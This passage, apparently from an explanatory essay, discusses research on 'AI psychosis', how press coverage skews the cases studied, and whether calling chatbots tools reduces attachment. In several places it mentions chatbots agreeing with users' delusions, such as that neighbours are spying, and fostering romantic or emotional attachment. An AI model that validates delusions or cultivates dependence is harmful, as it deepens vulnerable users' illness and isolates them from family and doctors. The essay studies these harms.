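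Reports of "AI psychosis" came later, and they influenced the research. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and his colleagues based their account on 17 cases from media reports, according to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. They found three common themes: people believed they had received a revelation about the nature of reality, believed the AI was sentient or divine, or formed a romantic bond or other attachment to it. The cases seemed to involve clear delusions, but none of the hallucinations or disordered thinking found in schizophrenia.

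Journalists' choices may have influenced both findings. Reporters need people who can give a coherent account, which someone with badly disordered thinking may be unable to do. The absence of disordered thinking could therefore be a real feature of these cases or a result of who was able to talk to the press.

These themes may also seem common because they make good stories. Suppose that chatbots play a part in 1,000 people's delusions. In 900 cases, the chatbot agrees that the neighbours are spying, and in the other 100, the person believes it is a god or a lover. If newspapers report one in 300 of the first kind and one in seven of the second, researchers who rely on the press will find three cases about neighbours and 14 about gods or lovers, so the rarer kind will look typical.

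Researchers can then reuse the same stories. Peters, relying on published reports, treats what appears to be the Setzer case as a possible bizarre delusion about a conscious chatbot. Nielsen and Osler mention no such delusion in their summary of that case. When several papers discuss one newspaper story, a reader may mistake it for several pieces of evidence.

Hospital records depend less on the press, and those from Vanderbilt are less dramatic, mostly showing existing symptoms getting worse. But press coverage can influence these records too, since a doctor who has read about AI psychosis is more likely to ask about chatbots and write down the answer.

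### Warning, stigma or script

Coverage of these cases could warn people, stigmatise chatbot users or give someone who is becoming ill a pattern to follow, and a single article could do all three.

Media coverage may serve as a warning. A husband who has read about such a case may recognise what is happening to his wife several weeks earlier. The Scientific American article also includes Morrin's advice to relatives to avoid judging the person or endorsing the delusion, and to encourage breaks from AI. Users themselves may be harder to warn. Most people in the priming experiment did not accept that their chatbot was manipulative, even though the researchers had told them it was.

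Stigma could undo some of the good that media coverage does. Morrin cautions that directly challenging someone's beliefs can make them defensive and distrustful. A headline about psychosis might have a similar effect on a frightened user, who could then hide the chats from family and doctors. The headline might also lead people to suspect mental illness in anyone who is fond of a chatbot companion. Peters hopes that recognising the protective role of some false beliefs will reduce this stigma.

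Coverage could also influence what delusions are about, because the mere idea of a technology, such as satellites or implanted chips, has been enough to inspire paranoia. A famous story about a chatbot that reveals hidden truths could become the basis of another person's delusion. That would not necessarily make more people ill. If coverage changed only the content of delusions, hospitals would see more about chatbots and fewer about satellites, but the total would stay the same. A rise in the total would be more worrying, though coverage would be only one possible cause.

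Alarming stories may also make AI seem more human. Hou and colleagues gave 97 people articles about catastrophic risks from AI. After reading them, participants viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and used more human terms to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot. The researchers compared participants only with themselves before reading, so something other than the articles could explain part of the change. The articles also covered catastrophe rather than psychosis, but the result is plausible for both subjects because a story in which a chatbot seduces or deceives someone presents the chatbot as a character.

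### Calling a chatbot a tool

Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, argue that people should treat conversational AI mainly as a tool that supports human systems, rather than as a substitute for human relationships. In their view, treating it as a companion hides how one-sided the exchange is, because the system has no vulnerability and can't be held to account. They draw on existing research in psychiatry, psychology and computer science, and they report no trial of framing AI as a tool in their summary.

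Freire and colleagues review suggestions for more careful wording. A writer could say that a system's output contains the answer, rather than that the system knows it. "Mirage" could replace "hallucination", which implies that the software perceives things. Some researchers prefer to compare a language model to a library rather than to a "junior scientist", which suggests understanding and initiative. But the library comparison can mislead too, because a library doesn't compose new sentences.

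The experiments give these proposals limited support. If Hou and colleagues are right, replacing individual words will do little, at least in the short term. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the tool video did not reduce people's belief that language models have mental capacities. People also trusted the output more after the tool video than after the companion video (4.77 compared with 4.31 out of 7).

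In the second experiment, people who watched the machine video agreed with Theta's self-contradictory answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups. Explaining how a chatbot works may therefore encourage more caution than calling it a tool, which draws attention to its uses. But this evidence comes from factual questions, and people who want comfort may respond differently.

The larger difficulty is that a chatbot can encourage attachment even when it is called a tool. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmth strengthened attachment even though people still saw the chatbot as closer to a tool than to a friend. Joan would have learned nothing new from hearing her chatbot called a tool, and the label might even have made the bond harder to notice, because few people expect to become attached to something they use for work.
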